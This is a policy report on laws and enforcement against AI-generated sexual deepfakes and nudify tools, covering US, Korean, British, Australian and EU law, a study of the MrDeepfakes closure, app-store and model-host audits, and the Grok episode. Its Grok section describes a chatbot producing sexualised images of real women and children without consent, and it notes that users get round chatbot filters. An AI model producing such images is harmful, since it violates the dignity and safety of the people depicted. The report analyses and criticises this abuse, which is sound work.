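| Australia (federal law) | Not by itself | Yes, since 2024 | No | Through safety rules that a regulator enforces |

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and the criminal part took effect at once. For an AI-made image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Since 19 May 2026, websites have also had to remove a reported image and its copies within 48 hours. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and explains it in advice reprinted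 by the Hays Post (2026). On 20 May 2026, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

South Korea has gone furthest in punishing individuals. In 2024 people used AI to make fake nudes of girls and young women at more than 500 schools and universities, shared them in large Telegram groups and blackmailed some of the victims, according to a Spiegel report quoted by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated systems. That autumn the National Assembly made it a crime to possess, buy or watch a sexual deepfake, punishable by up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing one from five years to seven, and stopped requiring prosecutors to prove that the maker meant to distribute it.

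South Korea's National Police Agency recorded 1,202 deepfake sex-crime cases in 2024, up from 180 in 2023. It caught 682 suspects, 548 of them teenagers. Over the year to October 2025 it caught more than 3,500 people for online sexual offences of all kinds. Deepfakes made up about a third of the cases, and most of the deepfake suspects were again teenagers. We can't tell from these figures whether the law reduced the abuse, because publicity makes victims more willing to report, new offences give police more to charge people with, and officers were running special crackdowns. But they do show that a government that copies South Korea will have to decide what to do with large numbers of offenders who are still at school.

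In England and Wales, sharing intimate images without consent, real or fake, became a specific offence in January 2024. Making a fake one, or asking someone else to make it, has been a crime since February 2026, even if no one shares it. The internet policy news service Digital Watch reports that the government has also been legislating against the tools used to make these fakes, and that ministers want internet providers to block sites that refuse to comply with British rules. The Next Web reports that Britain planned to ban the tools by the end of 2026.

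In 2024 Australia made it a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of six years, to share a sexual image of someone, including a deepfake, without their consent. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can also ask a court for civil penalties. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes, the forum whose closure is discussed below.

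### The European ban on nudify tools

Until 2026, EU law dealt with sexual deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the ban through the European Parliament, told Euronews that lawmakers saw a gap and used a package of changes to the AI Act to fill it. The Grok episode made the gap hard to ignore. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the episode as a test of whether existing European law could prevent and address this abuse.

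The AI Act prohibits anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel clause covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

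A supplier breaks the rule if it offers a system whose purpose is to make such images, such as a nudify site. It also breaks the rule if it offers a general image generator or chatbot without adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". An AI company is therefore liable if ordinary users can repeatedly get nude pictures of real people out of its model and it has not taken proper steps to stop them, but not merely because one determined user once did so.

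The operative article of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to measures that "reliably prevent" the images. The preamble, which courts and regulators use to interpret the article, is less strict. It treats measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The measures it lists include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of abuse. Suppliers must also respond when people get round the safeguards. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that users can evade the blocks that OpenAI and Google already have, so regulators will need to decide how much evasion to tolerate. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

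The consent rule is stricter for nudify sites. The supplier of a tool meant for making sexual images of real people must have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. A performer who wants AI images of herself can still use such a tool. The rule should exclude the checkbox that most nudify sites use, because the person uploading the photo ticks it, and he may be an unreliable source on whether the person shown consented.

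The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures, nudes of people who don't exist, retouching that leaves an intimate picture no more explicit than before, or images in which the person's intimate parts stay covered. It therefore does not cover a fake of a real woman in a bikini or underwear, even if its maker wants to humiliate her. Many of Grok's users asked for pictures of this kind, and the women in them would have to rely on other laws.

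The ban also hardly reaches private users, so it is best understood as a rule for suppliers. It forbids the use of an AI system by a "deployer", a term the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If a schoolboy makes a fake nude of a classmate, the case falls under national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state to criminalise, by June 2027, sharing such images with the public if the sharing is likely to cause serious harm, but it lets national parliaments decide whether to criminalise making them privately.

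The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower, and most nudify operators probably fall into this category. A firm with €2 million in annual revenue would face at most €140,000. If half its revenue is profit, it could pay the maximum every year and keep most of that profit. The fine is therefore a much weaker deterrent for the businesses that prompted the law than for a company the size of Google. A stronger threat is that EU product law lets national authorities take a product off the market and, as a last resort, require internet companies to restrict access to a website.

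Those authorities are still getting started. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, names national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers, and the Commission's AI Office shares the work. Germany gave the job to its telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. Ireland has a large role for its size because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there. Its AI office was five months old when the ban began. Austria had not named an authority by then, according to its Green party.

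Banning tools also raises a free-expression problem, which is easier to see in the United States. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt condemns both the tools and Grok but argues that Minnesota's law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. EU lawmakers tried to avoid this objection. In the preamble, they defend their ban as a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, allows images made with consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose suppliers. The bikini exemption is one drawback of this narrow scope.

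### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

The best evidence on how makers and sharers respond to a ban comes from the United States. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the President was expected to sign. A week later the deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down. Its operators said a critical service provider had permanently ended service. Nobody has confirmed a link between the vote and the shutdown. MrDeepfakes itself started because of an earlier closure, opening a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

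Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single event and studied what happened on three other sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. Website A, which they do not name for safety reasons, is a large forum with a section for fakes of adults it considers famous enough. Website B is a pornographic image board where users label their own uploads. On the third site, 4chan, they studied a board for adult requests. They read 1,000 opening posts from that board and judged 86.1% to be requests for synthetic NCII, mostly of private individuals. Posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

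Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated the effect with synthetic control, as Cunningham and Shah had for Rhode Island. They compared each section that hosted fakes with a mix of ordinary pornographic sections of the same site, weighted to match that section's weekly activity before the vote.

They then checked how easily such a gap could arise by chance. They repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected, and ranked all the sections by how far each departed from its mix after the vote relative to before. The p-value is the share of sections with a result at least as extreme as the fakes section's. If the fakes section ranks first among 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is the lowest possible with 27 sections, however large the effect.

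| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap after the vote | P-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
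| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sustained fall that they could distinguish from chance on any of the three sites. Five of the seven measures rose by more than any of the comparison sections did. They conclude that the shock moved activity between sites rather than suppressing it, and they compare this with what followed FOSTA.

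### Relocation, growth or both

The study measured the combined effect of a law's announcement and the loss of one forum. The platforms' duty to remove material began only in May 2026, nearly eight months after the data end. The criminal offence was in force for about the last 19 weeks of the data, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence that any of the three sites was taking material down. Like the findings from Northern Ireland, their results are a poor guide to what a well-enforced law would do.

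On Website A, the fakes section began to diverge from the comparison mix in mid-March, and the gap was obvious by mid-April, before the House voted. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to British online safety rules, which had a 16 March deadline. When they moved the start of the shock to that date, the estimated gap in posts barely changed, at 763 a week. This confirms that there was a change in the spring of 2025 but doesn't show that a law caused it.

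A more mundane explanation is that AI tools were getting better and easier to use during this period. That would raise activity in a section for AI fakes but not in the ordinary pornographic sections in the comparison mix. Technical progress would then appear as an effect of the vote. Matching the earlier trend corrects for this only if the tools kept improving at a steady pace. A better test would have compared the fakes sections with AI sections about subjects other than real people, though such sections may not have existed on these sites.

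On 4chan the evidence is weaker still. The whole site went down on 14 April and came back on 25 April, three days before the vote, so its boards were still recovering when the measurement began. Some boards may have recovered faster than others. The gap of 3,294 posts is large for a board that averaged about 10,300 a week, but with only ten boards to rank, even first place gives a p-value of 0.100, which most researchers would not call significant. The paper's table marks it as significant because it is the lowest value possible.

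On Website B, the section that grew was "AI-generated", which can include pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" section, for pictures altered to look like someone else, closely followed its comparison mix. "Celebrities" fell by 65 posts a week, a drop that could easily be chance. Users choose the labels themselves, so some may have stopped calling their uploads fakes once the law was in the news. The growth may also have been mostly in images of fictional people, which would not count as NCII.

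The study's largest gap is that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured only the sites that stayed open and did not subtract what MrDeepfakes lost. If posting moved from MrDeepfakes to the surviving sites, each of them could have grown while the total fell. Zeng and colleagues knew how many sex advertisements had disappeared from Backpage and Craigslist, so they could compare that loss with the number of new advertisements.

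A rough calculation suggests that total posting did not fall. MrDeepfakes had a reported 48,734 posts over its lifetime of about seven years, or some 134 a week. Website A alone gained 737 a week, so even if every MrDeepfakes user had moved there and kept posting at the average rate, they would account for less than a fifth of the rise. MrDeepfakes was probably busier at the end than on average, but it would have needed about five and a half times its average activity to supply the whole increase.

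Other figures in the paper also suggest growth. Of the 104,418 posts ever made in Website A's fakes section, 75,297 (72%) fell within the 48 weeks of the study. The counts from MrDeepfakes and Website A may not be comparable, since a post may be a long video on one site and a few pictures on the other. But relocation alone seems too small to explain the growth, and the underlying growth would make almost any ban look like a failure if it were judged only by whether the numbers went down.

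Post counts also don't measure audience size. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that their figures understate the growth in total engagement because they count contributors but not viewers. But the audience may have shrunk even if more people are posting, because a well-known site that anyone could find through a search engine closed, and part of Website A's fakes material is visible only to people with an account. For a victim, the number of people who see an image matters at least as much as the number who upload one.

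As with FOSTA, closing a famous site did not end the activity. The comparison is weaker on money, because people who advertised on Backpage needed an income, whereas many of those who fulfil requests on 4chan are unpaid. Cutting off payments might hurt the nudify industry without affecting this group. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro recommend more research on the social rewards that keep people posting.

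### The EU ban on its first day

The news site Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published the first check on the European ban on 2 December, within hours of its start. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports their finding that nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites opened normally from Germany and Italy that morning. In October the ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide.

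The researchers also tested the tools by uploading a photorealistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid exposing a real person. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content, eight started to process it without payment, and six produced a nude for free. *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Die Grünen for the Austrian Green MEP Lena Schilling, gives the last figure as five. It also reports that nine of the ten sites mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a simple checkbox.

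The ban protects identifiable people, and the face in this test belonged to nobody, so strictly speaking the researchers did not catch any site making a forbidden image. A site could claim that it screens out photos of real people, although it would have to explain how it tells them from lifelike pictures of invented people. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process uploads or a legal way to test the sites with photos donated by volunteers.

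Schilling compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that Green MEPs commissioned the research, so the Greens had an interest in the finding. But there is little reason to doubt it, because anyone in Berlin with a browser could have repeated the main test.

A check on the ban's first day can't show whether it will work, and is more useful as a starting point for later checks. Authorities had held their powers over these tools for only a few hours, and one of them did not exist yet. The Commission first asked the Apple and Google app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online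 platforms.

Measuring the ban's effect will take care because the market is changing quickly. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025 and more than 38 million a year later. The two lists of sites may differ, so the market may not have grown almost fourfold. But if it is growing at a similar rate, visits from the EU could rise after the ban and still be far lower than they would have been without it.

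A fairer test would compare EU visits with visits from elsewhere. In October 2026 the EU supplied about 17% of traffic to the ten sites. If enforcement works, that share should fall over the following months, even if worldwide traffic keeps rising. This measure could mislead, because some Europeans will use a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country, and operators can move to new web addresses. Researchers would need to follow the whole market, including sites outside the top ten, and could start with ISD's list of 181. They should also repeat the upload test, since a site that stays open but refuses photos of people who haven't consented would be a success for the law.

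### Where enforcement did close a service

The clearest case of enforcement cutting access comes from Australia. In September 2025 the eSafety Commissioner formally warned a British company that its nudify services were letting people create sexual images of children, in breach of Australian safety rules. Students had used the services to make fake nudes of Australian schoolchildren. The company faced fines of up to A$49.5 million. In November the regulator announced that the company had blocked Australian users from three services, which had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month.

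This is country blocking, in which a service refuses visitors whose internet address appears to be in a particular country. Regulators like it because the operator does the work, and the operator may agree to it more readily than to closing because the rest of its business survives. But the company can go on serving people elsewhere, including those who want fake nudes of Australians, and Australians can still get in with a virtual private network. The regulator's figure for the traffic the three services gave up doesn't show how many of those visits went to other nudify sites.

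Elsewhere the results have been more limited. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned a widely used nudify tool from processing Italian users' data, the legal news service MLex (2025) reported. Fourteen months later, users in Italy could still open nine of the ten largest sites, so the order against one operator had little effect on the market. The tenth site, which appeared to be offline when the EU ban began, was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU. This fits the view that a law works best on firms within its reach, though a single site could have closed for any reason.

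Britain also shows how much a regulator can miss. ISD found that 163 of its 181 nudify sites appeared to be reachable from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026. The other 18 may have blocked British visitors or been offline. Only two of the 163 checked that users were over 18, although British law requires sites that show pornography to do so. Indicator's *AI Nudifiers Continue to Reach Millions and Make Millions* found that some sites had shut after pressure from platforms, lawsuits and regulators, but that the industry as a whole had adapted. Graphika's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* reaches the same conclusion about August 2025 to March 2026.

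American authorities have seized some sites, and prosecutors in Manhattan took down 12 in 2026. A seizure removes a site's pictures for visitors everywhere, which country blocking can't do, but search engines may still list its pages. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, including 46 women, linked to deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight of the women were online at the time. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had disappeared, some of them after a seizure. A search for one of these politicians could still show their name beside the title of a pornographic page that no longer opened.

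## Choosing who must act: users, toolmakers, app stores, hosts and payment firms

South Korea has mostly pursued the people who make fakes, while Australia put pressure on a company that supplied the tools. Sex-work laws involve a similar choice among the seller, the buyer and third parties such as brothel owners. A user who uploads a photo to a nudify tool is roughly like the buyer, the toolmaker is like the brothel owner, and the app stores, hosts and payment companies between them are like Backpage. Nobody corresponds to the seller, so the choice depends mainly on how much abuse each kind of enforcement can prevent and how much lawful activity it stops.

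### Users

Only an offence that applies to individuals can reach someone who runs a free image model on his own computer. ISD points out that restrictions on platforms and payments miss such users because they need no commercial service. An offence of this kind also suits cases where the victim has a good idea who made the images. These cases are probably common, because makers most often target current and former partners. An offence that covers only sexual images made without consent stops almost no lawful activity.

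Users run little risk of getting caught, which weakens this approach. On 4chan, ISD found people arguing that nudifying a photo can't be illegal because the naked version doesn't exist. A well-publicised offence might put off people who believe this, but not people who know the law and expect to get away with it. The ten most-visited sites in ISD's survey had about 3.1 million visits from Britain between December 2025 and February 2026. If one visit in ten produced a fake nude of a real person, that would be about 100,000 images a month. If British police solved 1,000 cases a month, nearly as many as South Korea recorded in all of 2024, and each case involved one image, they would still miss 99% of the images.

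Teenagers, who made up most of the suspects in South Korea, are the hardest group to deal with. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, cite a count of publicly reported incidents at 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students. Prosecution can give a 15-year-old a criminal record for something he thought of as a prank, but doing nothing leaves his victim in a classroom with him. A reasonable compromise is to keep the offence for all ages but prosecute teenagers only if they threaten someone, sell the images, share them widely or do it again. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, but probably not by much, because the police can catch so few makers.

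### Makers of dedicated tools

Closing a dedicated nudify service does very little harm to lawful users, because these services don't try to restrict their use to images of consenting people. *10 Nudify websites examined*, by the Dutch foundation Offlimits, reports that none of the ten sites checked for consent. The foundation tested them with AI-generated pictures of women and children, and most sites did nothing to stop someone uploading a photo of a minor.

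Offlimits argues that existing law already covers the operators of undressing tools. The service makes the image and keeps it on its own servers, so an operator whose tool undresses a child may count as a producer of child abuse material. European data protection law requires the consent of the person shown. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a service to disclose who runs it and who represents it in the EU, and any member state can take action against a service that does not.

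Finding the operators is harder. ISD found that 144 of the 181 sites it examined hid their owners' names in public domain registration records. It identified 14 companies, and none kept its registrations in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest services had registered in both England and Belize, and used separate companies to collect payments and run the service.

However, the market is less scattered than it looks. ISD studied 28 sites closely and identified at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator. Closing one address does little when the operator has others ready, but prosecuting the operator could close several sites at once. Civil lawsuits also depend on reaching the operator. Meta is suing one provider for advertising on its platforms, but a judgment achieves little if nobody can identify the defendant or recover the money.

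### The Grok episode

A mainstream chatbot can offer the same capability to millions of people who would never look for a nudify site. In late December 2025, Grok gained an editing feature that let X users alter photos of real people with a short written request. According to ISD, users typically posted these requests as replies to pictures that women had shared themselves, often in threads that became increasingly vulgar. The woman and anyone else reading the replies could see the result.

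Several groups tried to count the images. The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately cautious estimate. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. Using AI-assisted analysis, it judged 12,995 of the sampled images to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled up that share to estimate a total of 3 million. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, drew its images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, Computer Weekly reports. The table compares their results with those of the later study by Fontana and colleagues.

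| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of images, or 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Synthetic NCII | About 3% of conversations in which Grok made an image |

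The first three counts are based on how pictures looked, which does not show whether the person was real or had agreed, so they are not counts of NCII. Daffalla and colleagues cite a separate estimate that Grok was producing synthetic NCII at a peak of 6,700 images an hour. CCDH's total averages about 11,000 an hour, so its category must be much broader. CCDH's figure of 23,000 images of children is less certain than the overall total because it comes from only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

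The drop from 65% to 3% overstates any improvement because the two studies measured different things. ISD's count of posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance is a better guide because it used one method throughout. ISD counted more than 428,000 such posts between November and 1 April, most of them between late December and 11 January, with about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Media attention also faded over these months, so X's new restrictions may explain only part of the decline.

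X first limited the feature to paying users, which made the abuse more expensive without forbidding it. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into bikinis and other revealing clothes, but the fix was incomplete. Engadget reports that the separate Grok app was still undressing people after that date, and in late March ISD could still find sexualised images from December on X. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content was still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports findings that Grok kept making sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented.

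ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests, so better safeguards were clearly possible. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X filed three such reports and did not mention Grok as a risk in any. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

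Governments reacted quickly at first. Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, and SpaceDaily reports that several others followed. Britain, India, Malaysia, the United States and the European Commission started investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

None of the major cases seems to have ended in a penalty. In the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom said it would now concentrate on illegal content. It had dropped the part of the case about children seeing pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers withdraw their services. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*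 reports that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act does not cover generating them in that way.

The European Commission's case was also unresolved on 3 December. Any decision could take a long time to have effect, judging by an earlier penalty. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

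X changed Grok within about three weeks, when it was under threat of investigation and some countries were already blocking it, while regulators have spent almost a year without reaching a decision. The threat probably mattered, but nobody can say how much of the change came from fear of the law and how much from bad publicity. The methods also affect lawful users differently. Blocking Grok cuts off everyone who uses it for ordinary questions, while a filter on sexual edits of real people mostly affects those who want to edit pictures of themselves, and some satirists.

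### App stores

Apple and Google already ban apps that undress people. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested the results on AI-generated pictures of women. Its report *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identifies 55 apps at Google and 47 at Apple that could show the women naked or barely dressed. Of these, 38 were in both stores, making 64 different apps. Users had downloaded them 705 million times and spent $117 million on them, of which the stores take up to 30%.

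The download figure overstates the demand for fake nudes, because many of the apps were general video makers, face swappers or dress-up apps. Still, once the stores had the list, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, though the Tech Transparency Project counted 27, and Google removed 31. A Polish developer strengthened the filters in its Android app within days.

In April the watchdog repeated the exercise and found 18 apps at Apple and 20 at Google, according to Android Authority's *Apple and Google reportedly point users to ‘nudify’ apps despite banning them* (2026). Together they had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. The stores' own advertisements and search suggestions led people to the apps, many of which had ratings that let children download them. Apple removed 15 more. New apps had appeared within months of the first removals, so the stores need to keep checking for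 them.

Other checks were more encouraging. ISD easily found nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same searches returned none in June. Offlimits found no app in either store made specifically for nudity. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that AlgorithmWatch's early tests with store data also found few obvious cases. The results probably differ because a store can easily remove apps with "undress" in the description, while the Tech Transparency Project tested what ordinary-looking apps could do.

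Daffalla and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly. They collected 420 apps by searching for "face swap" and found 155 that worked and let users combine any two photos. On each, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied by sex and skin tone. They did not try to bypass safeguards.

| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
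| Made the nude image for all four pairs | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) | 109 |
| Refused some pairs | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Refused all four pairs | 10 | 20 | 30 |

None of the 155 apps mentioned nudity in its store description, and popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. Indicator found that many developers advertise on pornography sites while keeping their store pages tame, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). Of the 16 apps that refused only some pairs, eight failed only on people with darker skin and three failed only on people with lighter skin. A store that tested filters only with pictures of white people would therefore approve apps that leave other people unprotected.

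The gap between the two stores suggests that rules help. Google requires apps with generative AI to block the content it restricts, and Apple has no such specific policy. The developers may differ in other ways, and even at Google most of the apps failed. But 30 apps refused every time, so ordinary developers can build a filter that works against a casual user. Apple and Google could run the same four tests before approving an app. Apps that passed could still put a friend's face on a film poster, so lawful users would lose almost nothing. Some people would switch to websites, and nobody has measured how many, but a teenager who won't look beyond the app store would find it much harder to make sexual images.

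### Model hosts

Removing an app does not remove the model behind it. Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models and users can run tools through pages called Spaces. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* describes an audit in which AI Forensics gave a plain request to the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site, and seven undressed the woman in the picture. Only 3% of the Spaces AI Forensics audited moderated their output, although Hugging Face's rules forbid non-consensual sexual imagery.

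AI Forensics also set up a Space that produced no images and recorded what people asked for. It received more than 1,000 requests in a week. Nearly three-quarters were sexual, and 83% of those asked it to undress the person in an uploaded photo. Women were 95% of the targets. Almost 7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, concerned a child, though nobody had advertised the tool for adult use. We can't infer demand across the whole site from one small Space, but the requests show that people use such tools for more than innocent editing.

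Defenders of open-source software reply that Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose. They argue that if it is responsible for what users do, so is any company that stores code or rents out computers. They would build the safeguard into the model and hold the user legally responsible.

This argument is strong for files that people download, because a host can't supervise what happens on someone else's computer, and deleting a general image model would also take it away from artists and researchers. It is weaker for Spaces, which process the photo on the site itself, because a host can filter a running tool's output without deleting the model behind it. A host can also remove models that imitate a real person without that person's consent. These steps would stop people who rely on someone else to run the software, but not a determined user who already has it.

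### Search, advertising, hosting and payment

ISD used estimates from a web analytics firm to work out how visitors reached the ten busiest nudify sites between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Route | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the address or using a bookmark | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Search engine results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
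| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Not all of these visits concerned nudity, because ISD included image editors and face-swap sites that lacked safeguards. By these figures, search engines are a more promising target than advertising. ISD found links to nudify tools on the first page of results at Google, Bing and Yahoo, often through articles ranking the "best" ones. Search engines could remove those articles from their results without any loss to the public, as long as they kept news reports and advice for victims. This would do little to stop people who already know a tool's address.

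Advertising probably matters more than its 2.7% share, since someone who first saw a tool in an ad may type its address the next time. Meta bans ads for these tools and blocks searches for words like "nudify". Yet Indicator (2025) found at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September 2025, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. Visits to ten leading sites rose 4% over six months that year. Advertising is still an easy place to intervene, because Meta takes money for each ad and can check it before it runs.

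X did less than Meta. When Marsh reported a post that invited users to see a neighbour without clothes, X replied that the post did not break its rules. X also refused AlgorithmWatch's request for research data, while Apple's and Google's app stores supplied theirs. Indicator found that one popular nudify service was paying X for a blue badge.

Some services that nudify sites rely on would be easy to withdraw but also easy to replace. Six of the ten sites Indicator checked let users sign in with a Google account. Google could end this without affecting anyone else, but most of the sites Offlimits tested simply used an email address. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, served 104 of ISD's 181 sites, and it and one other firm together served about three-quarters. ISD thinks that a few such companies could disrupt much of the market, but warns that operators could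 quickly switch providers unless the companies acted together. It found no sign that the firms knew how these customers used their services.

Payment companies can threaten the operators' income. ISD found Square's name on 39 sites, Stripe's on 25 and PayPal's on 20, though it did not check whether the accounts worked. Some sites appeared to take cards but converted the payment into cryptocurrency, and one recruited people to collect money through their personal accounts, so some operators are already prepared for a ban by card companies. These workarounds still add cost and make payments look less trustworthy, which may put off casual buyers. But most of these services give away the first few images, so a payment ban won't stop a schoolboy who wants one picture until the operator can no longer fund free samples.

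If regulators enforce the law through payment companies, those companies may drop every customer who sells sexual content. American sex workers lost accounts, and sometimes the money in them, when firms reacted to risk this way. A regulator can reduce that danger by giving payment firms a list of services that break the law, with reasons and a right of appeal, instead of telling them to avoid "adult" businesses. The same applies to Cloudflare and search engines.

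### Which targets to put first

The best first target is the supplier that offers image editing to a mass audience, whether through a chatbot or an app store. A filter there reaches millions of casual users and leaves the lawful service available. Regulators can also find these companies and fine them. The evidence that filters reduce abuse is only suggestive, since it consists mainly of the drop in requests to Grok and the difference between Apple's and Google's apps. Nobody has counted how many people who encountered a filter went elsewhere.

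Dedicated toolmakers come next. Acting against them does even less damage to lawful activity, but governments can't reach many of them directly. Pressure on search engines, hosts and payment firms is most useful against these operators, because it can hurt a business even when courts can't find its owner. The return of sex advertising after Backpage closed suggests that this pressure works best when several firms act on the same list at the same time. Model hosts should moderate the tools they run, but bans on general models would do more harm than good.

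Individual users should still be legally liable, particularly adults who use the content for blackmail, sell it, or target someone they know. According to Marsh, X blamed users' prompts for what Grok produced. Users are partly to blame, but so is a company that supplies the tool without safeguards. Police can't investigate most individual makers, so a government that relies mainly on penalties for users will probably end up, like Northern Ireland, with a ban that leads to very few arrests.

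Brothel-keeping laws and site closures can harm people who sell sex by choice, so reformers have good reason to distrust laws aimed at third parties who help sex workers do business. Nudify services are different because they do nothing for the person in the picture, who is not harmed when a service loses its app, host or bank. Cutting off these services could instead harm performers and others who make lawful sexual content and depend on the same companies.

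## Allowing, restricting or banning consensual and fictional content

The case for banning NCII rests on missing consent, so it doesn't apply to images of performers who agreed to license their likeness, or to stories about invented adults, which depict nobody who could object. Governments and companies treat this content very differently. In the United States, an adult can download an image model and make pictures of fictional adults with little interference. China sends people to prison for selling erotic chatbots. The biggest chatbot companies either refuse sexual requests or accept some on conditions.

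### Open image models

People download open image models and run them on their own computers. The company that released the model never sees the request, so nobody checks the user's age or asks who is in the picture. General law still applies, and in the United States it is a crime to make sexual images of children or to publish a fake nude of a colleague. Hardly any rules deal specifically with sexual images of fictional adults.

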